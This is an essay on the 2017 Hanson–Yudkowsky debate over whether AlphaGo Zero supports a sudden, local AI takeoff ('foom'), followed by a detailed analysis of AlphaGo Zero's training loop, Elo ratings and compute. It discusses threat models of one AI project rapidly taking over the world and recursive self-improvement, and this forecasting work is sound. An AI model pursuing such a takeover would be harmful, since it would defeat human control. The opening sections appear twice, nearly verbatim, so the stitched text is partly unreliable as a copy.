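# The 2017 Hanson–Yudkowsky exchange on AlphaGo Zero and sudden AI takeoff

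## The 2008 debate and how AlphaGo Zero reopened it

The AI-foom debate is a disagreement between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about how advanced artificial intelligence will arrive. "Foom" is their name for an event in which one AI system, or the project that runs it, rapidly becomes more capable than the rest of the world combined. Yudkowsky expected something like this, while Hanson thought it possible but unlikely. They argued about it at length in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, and again in front of an audience in 2011. In October 2017 they returned to it because of AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. It had learned the board game Go by playing against itself (self-play), and had become stronger than any human player without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side. Hanson replied that one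 more simple tool for one narrow task is almost no evidence about general intelligence.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) contains most of the earlier argument. It reprints the blog posts and adds a transcript of the 2011 event. Hanson was at that time an associate professor at George Mason University and a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit that published the book.

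### Fast, and local

On 1 December 2008 Yudkowsky described his prediction as "a fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He expected the resulting AI to be far smarter than anything else around and able to quickly produce technology that humans would need decades to develop, probably including full-scale molecular nanotechnology (the engineering of machines at the molecular scale). He remarked that most critics objected to "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local".

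In 2011 Hanson said that smart machines would quite likely make the world economy grow much faster than it does now. When an audience member asked whether a room-sized object from a thousand years in the future could be enough to take over the world, he was sure it could. But he doubted that one group would get that far long before everyone else. Takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, does not settle that question by itself, because a group's lead also depends on how fast its competitors are moving. An AI might need a year to go from a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability. Hanson pointed out that a year is a long time in an economy that doubles every month, and that if everyone shares improvements as they appear, the other machines will have improved too.

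So the two men could agree on a very rapid transformation and still disagree about foom. Their disagreement rested on three cruxes, a crux being a point that would change someone's conclusion if it came out the other way:

- Does the power of a mind come mainly from its basic design, or from the sheer amount it knows?
- Can one project outrun a whole economy of rivals who trade, copy and leak?
- When an AI improves its own design, does growth start to follow new rules, or is this one more case of tools helping to make better tools?

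### Architecture or content

Hanson gave the first crux its vocabulary. "Architecture" in this debate is the basic design and learning method of a mind or an AI system, as opposed to what it knows. "Content" is accumulated knowledge, skill and detail, whether a head, a culture or a piece of software holds it. (Engineers also speak of a neural network's architecture, meaning the layout of its layers, which is a much narrower thing.)

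In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the work of the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. In the 1980s Lenat had written Eurisko, a program that could revise some of its own rules of thumb. He then turned to Cyc, an enormous, hand-coded base of everyday knowledge. Yudkowsky thought Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built, and that Lenat had been wasting his life ever since. Hanson replied that anyone who admired Eurisko that much should consider what Lenat concluded from it, that "architecture is overrated" and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. On this view, people have to enter knowledge by hand until the system knows enough to ask questions, read and learn for itself. Hanson added that if Lenat was right, a foom that starts from a better architecture becomes less plausible. He admitted that Cyc held such a small fraction of common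 sense that it gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon.

Yudkowsky replied scathingly in the comments under that post. He proposed replacing every English name inside a program with a random symbol to see what the program could still do. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would play exactly as before. Cyc would perhaps still count and check some simple logic, but the rest of its knowledge would turn out to be labels that meant something only to its programmers. Hanson objected that doing the same to every word a person hears or speaks would ruin that person's ability to converse, so the test is a poor measure of what someone knows. I think Hanson had the stronger argument on this point, though it didn't show that Cyc was on the way to general intelligence.

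## The 2008 debate and how AlphaGo Zero reopened it

The AI-foom debate is a long-running disagreement between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about how advanced artificial intelligence will arrive. "Foom" is their name for one AI system, or the one project that runs it, rapidly becoming more capable than the rest of the world combined. Yudkowsky expected something like this, while Hanson thought it possible but unlikely. They argued about it at length in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, and again in front of an audience in 2011. They returned to it in October 2017 because of AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. It had learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and had become stronger than any human player. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side. Hanson replied that one more simple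 tool for one narrow task is almost no evidence about general intelligence.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) contains most of the earlier argument, including the blog posts and a transcript of the 2011 event. Hanson was then an associate professor at George Mason University and a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit that published the book.

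### Fast, and local

On 1 December 2008 Yudkowsky described his prediction as "a fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, not the years or decades others might think of. The resulting AI would be far smarter than anything else around and could quickly produce technology that humans would need decades to develop, probably including full-scale molecular nanotechnology (engineering machines at the scale of molecules). Most critics, he remarked, objected to "fast", while Hanson objected to "local".

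In 2011, Hanson said that smart machines would quite likely make the world economy grow much faster than it does now. When an audience member asked whether a room-sized object from a thousand years in the future could be enough to take over the world, he had no doubt that it could. But he doubted that one group would reach that level of technology long before everyone else. Takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, does not settle that question by itself, because a group's lead also depends on how fast its competitors are moving. For example, one AI might need a year to go from a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability. Hanson pointed out that a year is a long time in an economy that doubles every month, and that if everyone shares improvements as they appear, the other machines will have improved too.

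So the two men could agree on a very rapid transformation and still disagree about foom. Their disagreement rested on three cruxes, a crux being a point that would change someone's conclusion if it came out the other way:

- Does the power of a mind come mainly from its basic design, or from the sheer amount it knows?
- Can one project outrun a whole economy of rivals who trade, copy and leak?
- When an AI improves its own design, does growth start to follow new rules, or is this one more case of tools helping to make better tools?

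### Architecture or content

"Architecture" in this debate is the basic design and learning method of a mind or an AI system, as opposed to what it knows. "Content" is Hanson's word for accumulated knowledge, skill and detail, whether a head, a culture or a piece of software holds it. (Engineers also speak of a neural network's architecture, meaning the layout of its layers, which is a much narrower thing.)

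In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over the work of the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. In the 1980s Lenat had written Eurisko, a program that could revise some of its own rules of thumb. He then turned to Cyc, a huge base of everyday knowledge that his project coded by hand. Yudkowsky thought Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built, and that Lenat had been wasting his life on Cyc. Hanson replied that anyone who admired Eurisko that much should consider Lenat's own conclusion from it, which was that "architecture is overrated" and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. On this view, people have to enter knowledge by hand until the system knows enough to ask questions, read and learn for itself. Hanson added that if Lenat was right, a foom that starts from a better architecture is less plausible. He admitted that Cyc held too little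 of common sense to give much reason to expect human-level AI soon.

Yudkowsky's reply in the comments under that post was scathing. He proposed testing a program by replacing every English name inside it with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. He argued that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would play exactly as before. Cyc would perhaps still count and check some simple logic, but the rest of its knowledge would be labels that meant something only to its programmers. Hanson objected that doing the same to every word a person hears or speaks would ruin that person's ability to converse, so it is a poor test of what someone knows. This is a fair objection to the test, but it doesn't show that Cyc was on the way to general intelligence.

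Yudkowsky's main example of the importance of architecture was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. In the 2011 debate, he said that chimpanzees share about 95% of human DNA, split from our line only about five million years ago, and have almost exactly the same brain areas as humans, though some are smaller. Evolution therefore had time for only a modest change in design, yet chimpanzees take no part in the economy. They do know things that people don't, such as how to fish ants out of a nest with a branch, but "there are no branches of science where the chimps do better" because of it.

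Hanson granted that something had happened to humans, and he proposed that it was culture. Language let people pass on what they had learned, so content accumulated over the generations. He predicted that if a group of humans with somewhat better brains were isolated in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because of everything it had already accumulated. He said chimpanzees are useless at work mostly because people have never managed to domesticate them. Yudkowsky asked whether domesticated chimpanzees would make good scientists. Hanson replied, to laughter, that plenty of laboratory jobs don't require much intelligence, which did not fully answer the question. Both explanations, culture and better brains, fit the human case, which is the only one available. A small change in the brain may have mattered enormously because it made culture possible. If so, the open question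 is how many more changes of that kind remain.

Yudkowsky put the number of missing insights at "about ten", not one or a thousand, and probably not a hundred. His example of an insight that size was Judea Pearl's work on causality, the mathematics of telling causes from correlations. He reasoned partly that the design of the brain cannot be very long, because the genome has only about thirty thousand genes for the entire body and is mostly repetitive DNA. The rest of his estimate was an impression from reading about what cognitive science did and didn't understand, which he called an intuitive judgement that was hard to quantify.

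A few days after the live debate Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, restated the crux as how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking are. He meant thinking in general, as opposed to thinking about particular topics, a restriction that would matter a good deal when the evidence on the table was a program for Go. Computer hardware and editable code did not count, since every competing team has those. He gave five reasons to think that powerful architectural insights are rare:

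- Research on innovation finds that most value comes from many small innovations, and that the useful, wide-ranging ones usually need a crowd of small ones to support them. Intelligence covers nearly all mental tasks, about as wide a range as there is.
- Whatever first set humans apart did not let them support a larger population at once. It raised the rate at which that ability grew, as farming and industry did later, and Hanson took this to mean that the gain lay in spreading innovations.
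- Older AI researchers report that new architectural ideas are almost always rearrangements of old ones.
- Lenat, having built the system Yudkowsky most respected, concluded that the obstacle was content.
- Most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods harder, and the recent ones from combining many small contributions. His example was Watson, IBM's quiz-show program.

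The first and last of these are claims about a track record, so a single striking program could strengthen or weaken them.

### One project or a whole economy

Hanson had opened the 2008 exchange on 12 November by describing an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself, round after round, until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what could persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. By his count, no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in history had been strong and lasting enough to change the world's growth rate substantially.

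Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would speed the building of more tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. This was about as good a head start as anyone could want, but it led nowhere near a takeover. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools had never made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson argued that a few key insights are seldom enough because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

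By 2011 he had a more exact account of when a lead lasts. Firms that settle in Silicon Valley know their secrets will leak as employees come and go, and they accept this because their rivals' secrets leak too. If one team has thirty insights that the others lack, the others probably have thirty that it lacks, so the net advantage is small. If only one insight matters, a single team may well be the only one to have it for a while. The first crux therefore affects the second, because one project can more easily own the missing pieces when they are few and large.

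Yudkowsky expected the first working AI to be a prototype, built by one research project that draws on published ideas and shares few of its own. He knew of no industry in which firms trade innovations only among themselves; research was either public or proprietary. He also complained that Hanson switched between claiming that a much better mind is out of reach and claiming that many groups will reach one at about the same time. The complaint has some merit, because Hanson's argument against the importance of architecture bears on the first claim and his argument about leaks bears on the second.

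Hanson did think one technology, whole-brain emulation, could give a single team a sudden lead. Engineers would scan a human brain and run a model of it on a computer. A nearly correct emulation is worthless, but a correct one works as well as a person, so the first team to succeed could very quickly make a great many workers if computing was already cheap. He thought that combination relatively unlikely.

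### Self-improvement or ordinary innovation

Yudkowsky replied to the Engelbart example that better tools helped Engelbart's team a little but didn't improve the brains using them. In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves its own design, which makes it better at making further improvements. In the collected 2008 posts, he gave the example of an AI that stores its memories with some algorithm X. The AI could treat writing a better storage algorithm as an ordinary programming problem, then install the result in itself.

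He explained the difference with money. A bond pays a fixed sum every year, and an owner who spends the payments accumulates income in a straight line, y = m·t, where m is the yearly payment and t the time. An owner who buys more bonds with each payment makes the rate of gain depend on what has already come in:

dy/dt = m·y, which gives y = e^(m·t) if y starts at 1.

The general step is from y = f(t) to dy/dt = f(y). Yudkowsky warned that solving such an equation would not describe a real self-improving AI. He used it to argue that the future contains a feedback loop that the past did not. Natural selection built human brains over hundreds of millions of years. For about the last ten thousand years, those brains have stayed roughly constant while knowledge compounded. An AI that rewrites its own thinking would use that knowledge to improve the intelligence that produces it.

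Recursive self-improvement need not produce an explosion. A compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run, may be able to optimise itself once and become perhaps 50% faster, but it never improves again. Eurisko made a few useful changes to its own rules and then stopped finding more. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile, where the outcome depends on whether each neutron releases 0.9994 or 1.0006 further neutrons. He concluded that a self-improving AI should "either flatline or blow up", and that a gentle climb at a pace comfortable for humans would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns. He cited evolution as evidence against strongly diminishing returns. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our body size, not a hundred times, so better minds did not become drastically harder to find as ours evolved.

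This argument concerns the shape of a curve, and its weak point is the step from the returns evolution got to the returns an engineer would get. Yudkowsky conceded there were "small conceivable loopholes", among them that insightful design might meet diminishing returns where blind selection had not. In a comment under the post, Hanson objected to the comparison itself. He said history already had cases in which growth through one channel opened further channels, and that one had to ask how similar those cases were before declaring this one new. In 2011 he added that computers had been around for decades without overwhelming the economy's growth rate. Yudkowsky answered that they had been running spreadsheets, and nothing like the algorithm in a human head.

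### From 2011 to October 2017

The live debate took place at the trading firm Jane Street Capital on 29 June 2011. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in farming or industry had. The audience began 45 to 40 in Yudkowsky's favour and ended 33 to 32 in Hanson's, with many more people undecided. Hanson discounted the win because contrarians usually gain votes at such events. The book followed in 2013, and a history on LessWrong, a discussion site that has hosted much of this argument, also lists a further post by Hanson in 2014.

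In March 2016 DeepMind gave them a new case to argue over when its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go professionals, by four games to one. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, which he wrote on Facebook after the second game and posted during the third, Yudkowsky (2016) said that everything about AlphaGo had happened as the "local" model would predict, because one company with a big insight had jumped far ahead. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, republished the text on 15 March with a note from him that AlphaGo's defeat in the fourth game had partly invalidated it. Hanson replied on Facebook and then on his blog that a Go program has the scope of one firm's product, which is much narrower than that of an economy.

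AlphaGo was imperfect evidence for Yudkowsky's view because DeepMind had trained part of it on human content, a large database of games. He mentioned in the same post that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had suggested the next step would be to learn Go from scratch. On 18 October 2017, Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced in *AlphaGo Zero* that DeepMind had done so.

Yudkowsky responded on Facebook within days, and Hanson answered him there. Hanson later dated the Facebook post to 17 October, which is probably a slip, since Yudkowsky was discussing a result that DeepMind announced on 18 October. Yudkowsky's text went up on MIRI's blog on 20 October. The LessWrong copy is stamped 2:18 a.m. on 21 October on GreaterWrong (2017), a mirror of LessWrong. That copy left out Hanson's Facebook comments, so he wrote a new reply for LessWrong, stamped 2:28 a.m. on 22 October. The two versions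 of Yudkowsky's text differ slightly. Both open with the claim that AlphaGo Zero was "an element of evidence" for his side, but the LessWrong version, Yudkowsky (2017), *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, also has a summary line with the stronger claim that the situation looked "nothing like the Hansonian hypothesis". MIRI's *November 2017 newsletter* (2017) linked to both men's contributions and to comments by Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher.

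Yudkowsky described Hanson's position "as I recall and as I understood", and the recollection is incomplete. He had Hanson setting domain knowledge and specialised components against architecture. In 2011 Hanson had expected the abilities of future AIs to come mainly from content and from computing power, and computing power dropped out of the 2017 account. With that caution, these are the inferences that Yudkowsky drew:

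- **Human knowledge.** AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go expertise and played better for it, so accumulated knowledge is a weak barrier to rapid gains in AI.
- **Simplicity.** DeepMind replaced two neural networks with one and got a stronger player, so architecture counts for a great deal.
- **One laboratory.** DeepMind did not need a market full of specialised component makers, so a single project can pull far ahead.
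- **Speed.** Go programs went in about two years from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human, and no program was redesigning itself. Something that looks like foom can therefore happen even without recursive self-improvement.
- **A closed game.** Go has fixed rules and allows self-play, but humans still took centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. To keep his position, Hanson would have to assume that the real world holds vital facts that even a very fast AI cannot pick up quickly.
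- **From Go to general intelligence.** AlphaGo Zero is not a general AI. But if even general AI must advance slowly, one domain at a time and with the help of a large market, then a program that lacks human generality should not have advanced like this.
- **Reality beyond both men.** Yudkowsky had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress, and he concluded that the truth lay further from Hanson's end of the spectrum than his own view did.

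## What AlphaGo Zero did and what its experiments show

Yudkowsky's inferences depend on how AlphaGo Zero learned and why it was stronger than earlier programs. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the training method in detail but doesn't state how many machines played the training games. Its experiments separate only some of the possible causes of the program's strength.

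### The training loop

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, while AlphaGo Zero uses a single network for both. Its input is the current arrangement of stones, the previous seven arrangements, and the colour to play. It has two outputs. The first, p, is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point and one for passing. The second, v, is a number between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win) that estimates the result for the player to move.

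DeepMind began with random values for the network's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it, written together as θ), so at first both outputs were worthless. The program then repeated four steps:

1. **Search.** In each position, the program looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores promising moves many times and keeps statistics on how they turn out. After 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, it has a new list of move probabilities, π, based on how often the search tried each move.
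2. **Play.** The program picks moves from π for both sides until the game ends. The result is z, which is +1 for positions where the player to move went on to win and −1 where that player lost.
3. **Train.** An optimiser adjusts θ so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.
4. **Repeat.** If the adjusted network plays better than the old one, it generates the next batch of games.

The search in step 1 makes the improvement possible. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a path of moves. At every point on the path, the program chooses the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus for moves that the network likes and the search has rarely tried:

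U = k · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Here P is the network's probability for the move and k is a constant. Suppose the search has run 100 simulations with k = 1. The network gave move A a probability of 0.6, and the search has tried it 80 times with an average value of 0.1. The network gave move B a probability of only 0.1, but the search has tried it four times with an average value of 0.4. Move A scores 0.1 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.17. Move B scores 0.4 + 0.1 × 10/5, which is 0.6, so the next simulation tries B. If B keeps doing well, it will get most of the visits, and π will favour B even though p favoured A.

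When a simulation reaches a position the search hasn't seen, the network evaluates it once and the program updates Q for every move along the path. Earlier versions of AlphaGo also ran "rollouts" at this stage, playing fast games to the end to see who won, but AlphaGo Zero doesn't.

For step 3, the optimiser reduces a single quantity, the loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the winner. If the network gave v = 0.2 and the player won, the error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the search's. If the search gave two moves 70% and 30% of its visits and the network gave them probabilities of 40% and 60%, this term is about 0.79. If the network had matched the search exactly, the term would be 0.61, its minimum. The third term is the sum of the squared parameters times a small constant, c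 = 0.0001. It discourages the network from fitting accidental details of the games.

The steps overlap in practice. The optimiser draws positions from the latest 500,000 games and produces a new version of the network every 1,000 adjustments. Each new version plays 400 games against the current best and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them. The best version then plays 25,000 games per round, so 4.9 million games amount to about 196 rounds. To keep the games varied, the program picks each of the first 30 moves at random, with probabilities given by π, instead of always taking the most probable move. It also adds random noise to the network's suggestions.

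Most of AlphaGo Zero's techniques were old. Self-play had already produced strong programs for backgammon, checkers and other games, though they relied on features that people had designed. In Go, self-play had reached only weak amateur level. Researchers working on Atari games had trained a network to imitate a tree search, but the search never used the trained network. AlphaGo Zero put the search inside the training loop, so that the network learned from the search and the search used the improved network.

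Silver and colleagues also list the knowledge of Go they built into the program. It had the rules, a scoring method, a network whose input matched the board's grid, and the fact that a position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections. They gave it no knowledge of strategy. It could even fill in its own "eyes", the empty points that keep a group of stones alive, which all previous programs had ruled out.

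### Two runs and five ratings

DeepMind ran the loop twice, each time from random parameters. The first run lasted about three days, produced 4.9 million games and used a network of 20 blocks, each a small stack of layers. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for several months and beaten Lee Sedol in Seoul in 2016. After 72 hours it played AlphaGo Lee under the conditions of that match, with two hours of thinking time for each side, and won 100 games to 0.

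After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played its self-play games much like a beginner, greedily capturing stones. By 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and of life and death (whether a group of stones can survive). It also found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later played some previously unknown ones more often. Unlike human beginners, who soon learn about "ladders" (running captures that can cross the whole board), AlphaGo Zero understood them only late in training.

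The second run lasted about 40 days, used a 40-block network and produced 29 million games. DeepMind then held a tournament at five seconds per move and rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point gap means the stronger side wins about 75% of games.

| Program | Elo | Hardware in the tournament | Start of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | 3,144 | 176 GPUs | Human games |
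| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | 3,739 | 48 TPUs | Human games |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | 4,858 | 4 TPUs | Human games |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 5,185 | 4 TPUs | Random play |
| The same network without search | 3,055 | Not stated | Random play |

GPUs are graphics processors, and TPUs (tensor processing units) are chips Google designed for neural networks. AlphaGo Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games. The version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days beat Master 89–11 in a 100-game match with two hours per player.

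The usual Elo formula gives the stronger player a winning chance of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the gap in ratings. (The paper's formula has e in place of 10, which would make the winning chance only 62% for a 200-point gap and contradict the 75% in one of its captions.) A gap of 327 points corresponds to about 87%, close to the 89 wins in the match. Ratings from games between related programs tend to be too high, so Silver and colleagues included the human matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to anchor the scale.

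The program still depended on looking ahead. Without search, the fully trained network was slightly weaker than AlphaGo Fan, and search added 2,130 points (last row of the table).

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win against AlphaGo Lee came from a three-day training run, and its win against Master came from a separate 40-day run. In *Zero performance*, a post to the computer-Go mailing list, Pascutto (2017) noted that the ratings for the three-day run stop at around 4,300. That is well below Master's rating, although the numbers aren't strictly comparable because DeepMind measured the training curve at a faster pace of play than the tournament. After three days, DeepMind therefore had a superhuman player that had never seen a human game, but its best program was probably still Master, which had learned from human games.

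### Which changes made it stronger

Two experiments in the paper hold some things fixed to isolate a cause. In the first, DeepMind trained a network with the same 20-block layout on human games from the KGS server, played mostly by amateurs. The network learned to predict the human's move, instead of π, and the result of the human game. It was stronger than AlphaGo Zero at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. After 72 hours, the human-trained network predicted 60.4% of the moves in KGS games it hadn't trained on, a record at the time.

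The self-taught network was the stronger player but worse at predicting human moves. On a set of professional games it predicted 49.0% of moves, against 54.3% for the twin. It was better at predicting who would win those games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. (The paper's text reverses this comparison, but its table of errors is clear.) The twin was trained only to imitate people and did not go on to improve through self-play, so its defeat doesn't show how useful human games are as a starting point.

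The second experiment compared network architectures. AlphaGo Lee had separate networks for moves and positions, each with 12 plain convolutional layers (layers that scan the board for local patterns). AlphaGo Zero has one "residual" network, a design from image recognition in which shortcuts around each block make very deep networks easier to train. DeepMind tested all four combinations of separate or combined networks with plain or residual layers. All four learned from the same 2 million self-play games and used the same search when they played. Changing from plain to residual layers added over 600 Elo, and combining the two networks added about another 600.

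Yudkowsky emphasised that DeepMind had simplified the program, and the gain from combining the networks supports him. Silver and colleagues attribute that gain partly to faster computation, but more to the way the two tasks force the network to find a representation that serves both. The other 600 points came from a more complicated network than AlphaGo Lee's. The 20-block version has 39 layers in its main body, where AlphaGo Lee had 12. Both results show that design matters a great deal in Go, but only the first came from simplifying the program.

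Neither experiment explains how much of AlphaGo Zero's lead came from doing without human games. The ratings allow a rough attempt, because AlphaGo Master is a halfway point. It had the same network architecture, learning algorithm and tree search as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games, and it kept AlphaGo Lee's hand-designed features and rollouts. The gap between Lee and the 40-day Zero divides as follows:

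- From Lee to Master: 4,858 − 3,739 = 1,119 points
- From Master to Zero: 5,185 − 4,858 = 327 points
- Total: 1,446 points

77% of the improvement came before DeepMind dropped human data. The remaining 327 points don't isolate the effect of dropping it, because at least three things changed at that step. Training began from random play, and DeepMind removed the hand-designed features and the rollouts. If removing the rollouts added 400 points, for example, then the other two changes together lowered the rating by 73. DeepMind also didn't publish how long it trained Master, so part of the gap could come from longer training.

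The 1,119 points also have several possible causes. The roughly 1,200 points from the network-architecture test don't show that the new layout explains the whole difference, because all four networks in that test learned from games played by a fully trained AlphaGo Zero. They therefore all benefited from the new learning algorithm. Silver and Hassabis gave most of the credit to the algorithm, writing that it "makes the system much more powerful and efficient". They may well be right, but no experiment in the paper measures the algorithm's contribution by training the new network with the old algorithm.

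### Four chips to play, thousands to train

Yudkowsky writes in the first sentence of his essay that AlphaGo Zero "uses 4 TPUs". The machine that played the matches had four of these chips, but training needed far more because it required generating millions of games.

The paper names the hardware that adjusted the network, 64 GPUs and 19 CPU servers, but not the number of machines that played the games. Course notes from the University of Alberta list it among the things that outsiders don't know. A single machine that takes 0.4 seconds per move can make only 648,000 moves in three days, or about 3,200 games. The number of machines follows from the games DeepMind reported:

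- 4.9 million games × 200 moves × 0.4 seconds = 392 million seconds, or about 12.4 years
- 392 million seconds ÷ 259,200 seconds in three days = about 1,500 machines

If each machine had four TPUs, as the match machine did, that makes about 6,000 chips.

This estimate assumes 200 moves per game, a typical value for human games, because the paper doesn't give the average length. Self-play games were shortened when the program resigned positions it evaluated as lost, though DeepMind disabled resignation in 10% of games as a check. The calculation also leaves out the games that tested each new version of the network, which would add about 280,000 games, or 6%. The least certain assumption is that each machine had four chips. If each had only one, the total would be about 1,500 chips.

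Other people did the same calculation and got similar answers. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) used 211 moves per game and arrived at 1,595 machines and 6,380 TPUs. Renting them at Google's cloud prices in March 2018 would have cost about $3 million for the short run and $35 million for the long one. McAllester's lecture slides, *AlphaZero Results* (2020), put the thinking time at about 8 years and the parallelism at about 1,000, which corresponds to games of roughly 130 moves. By comparison, DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate games for its next program, AlphaZero, which applied a more general version of the loop to chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

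Counting arithmetic operations gives an estimate of the computation that does not depend on the hardware used. In the network trained for 40 days, nearly every layer of the main body applies 256 filters to each of the 361 points, and each filter covers a 3 × 3 patch in 256 channels. Each of these layers takes 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 × 361, or about 213 million, multiplications and about as many additions. With 78 of them, one evaluation takes about 33 billion operations. Multiplying by 1,600 simulations per move, 200 moves per game and 29 million games gives about 3 × 10²³ operations. The research group Epoch AI lists 3.4 × 10²³ for the same run in its table *Compute-intensive models*.

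OpenAI's estimate was about half as large. In *AI and compute* (2018), it calculated that the largest training runs had grown by more than 300,000 times between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero. iTnews' *AI's compute hunger outpaces Moore's law* put AlphaGo Zero at around 1,800 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, so the total is about 1.6 × 10²³ operations. OpenAI aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three, and the estimates agree within that range.

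Repeating AlphaGo Zero's training was a daunting task for outsiders. Two days after the announcement, Pascutto rebuilt the 40-block network and timed it on a good consumer graphics card. A move that took DeepMind 0.4 seconds took him 9.3 seconds, and he calculated that repeating the 29 million games would take about 1,700 years. He had hoped to organise volunteers to share the work, and he asked the mailing list to tell him he had missed a factor of 100.

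Training scale matters to the debate because Hanson had credited most of AI's successes to cheaper hardware. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, found that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were the first systems trained with more than 10²³ operations, over ten times as many as any earlier system. (Epoch's figure for Master is a guess based on Zero's.) The 1,119-point gain from Lee to Master therefore came with much more computing power as well as a new design. Computing power can't explain the whole gain, since the four networks in the architecture test were trained on the same data and still performed very differently. How much of the rest came from better ideas and how much from more chips is unknown, because DeepMind didn't report training the old method at the new scale.

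Yudkowsky did consider hardware elsewhere in the essay, suggesting that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, the reason might be Google's TPUs, DeepMind's expertise, or both. But reading "4 TPUs" and "3 days" together makes DeepMind's effort seem far smaller than it was.

### Amplify, then imitate

Yudkowsky described the program's training as "Paul-Christiano-style capability amplification", borrowing an idea from Christiano, who had published his own reading of the result on 19 October 2017, the day after DeepMind's announcement. Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* treats the training loop as an example of a general method. The method starts with a weak but quick decision-maker and amplifies it by calling it many times on parts of a problem and combining the answers, which is slow but gives better decisions. It then trains the quick decision-maker to produce those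 better decisions directly, and repeats the process. In AlphaGo Zero, the network is the quick decision-maker and tree search is the amplifier. As the network improves, the search improves too, so the network's training target keeps changing.

Christiano was interested in this because of safety. Designers of a reinforcement learner must give it a reward to maximise, and it's hard to write one that captures what people care about. He proposed amplifying in a way that preserves good intentions, for example by letting a system whose goals are already roughly right think for longer. Outside Go, the quick decision-maker might answer questions, and the amplifier might break a hard question into easier ones. He did not think tree search would be safe if a system used it to pursue a simple goal in the real world.

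Christiano's summary wrongly described the amplifier as tree search plus "a rollout to see who wins". AlphaGo Zero's search has no rollouts, and Silver and Hassabis list their removal among the main differences from earlier versions. The search uses v to judge positions. The actual winner is known only after the self-play game ends, and is then used in training. Christiano may have had those finished games in mind. The mistake doesn't affect his main point, which requires only that the search make better choices than the network alone.

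The finished games matter more for the comparison with other tasks. A commenter on the post observed that every game of Go has a winner, even if both sides play badly, and that this ties the network's predictions to real outcomes. A system that learns to answer questions by consulting copies of itself has no such signal. Someone replying in the thread agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" in this sense than the general recipe.

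### A fixed learning algorithm

AlphaGo Zero's training resembled recursive self-improvement in that a better network gave a better search, which in turn gave the network better training data. But training changed only θ, not the program's design, so the program became much better at Go without becoming better at designing programs that learn Go. DeepMind chose the network architecture, the search procedure, the loss, the 1,600 simulations and the 55% threshold before the run and kept them fixed throughout. People also set the schedule for the learning rate, which scales the adjustments to θ. It fell from 0.01 to 0.001 after 400,000 steps and to 0.0001 after 600,000.

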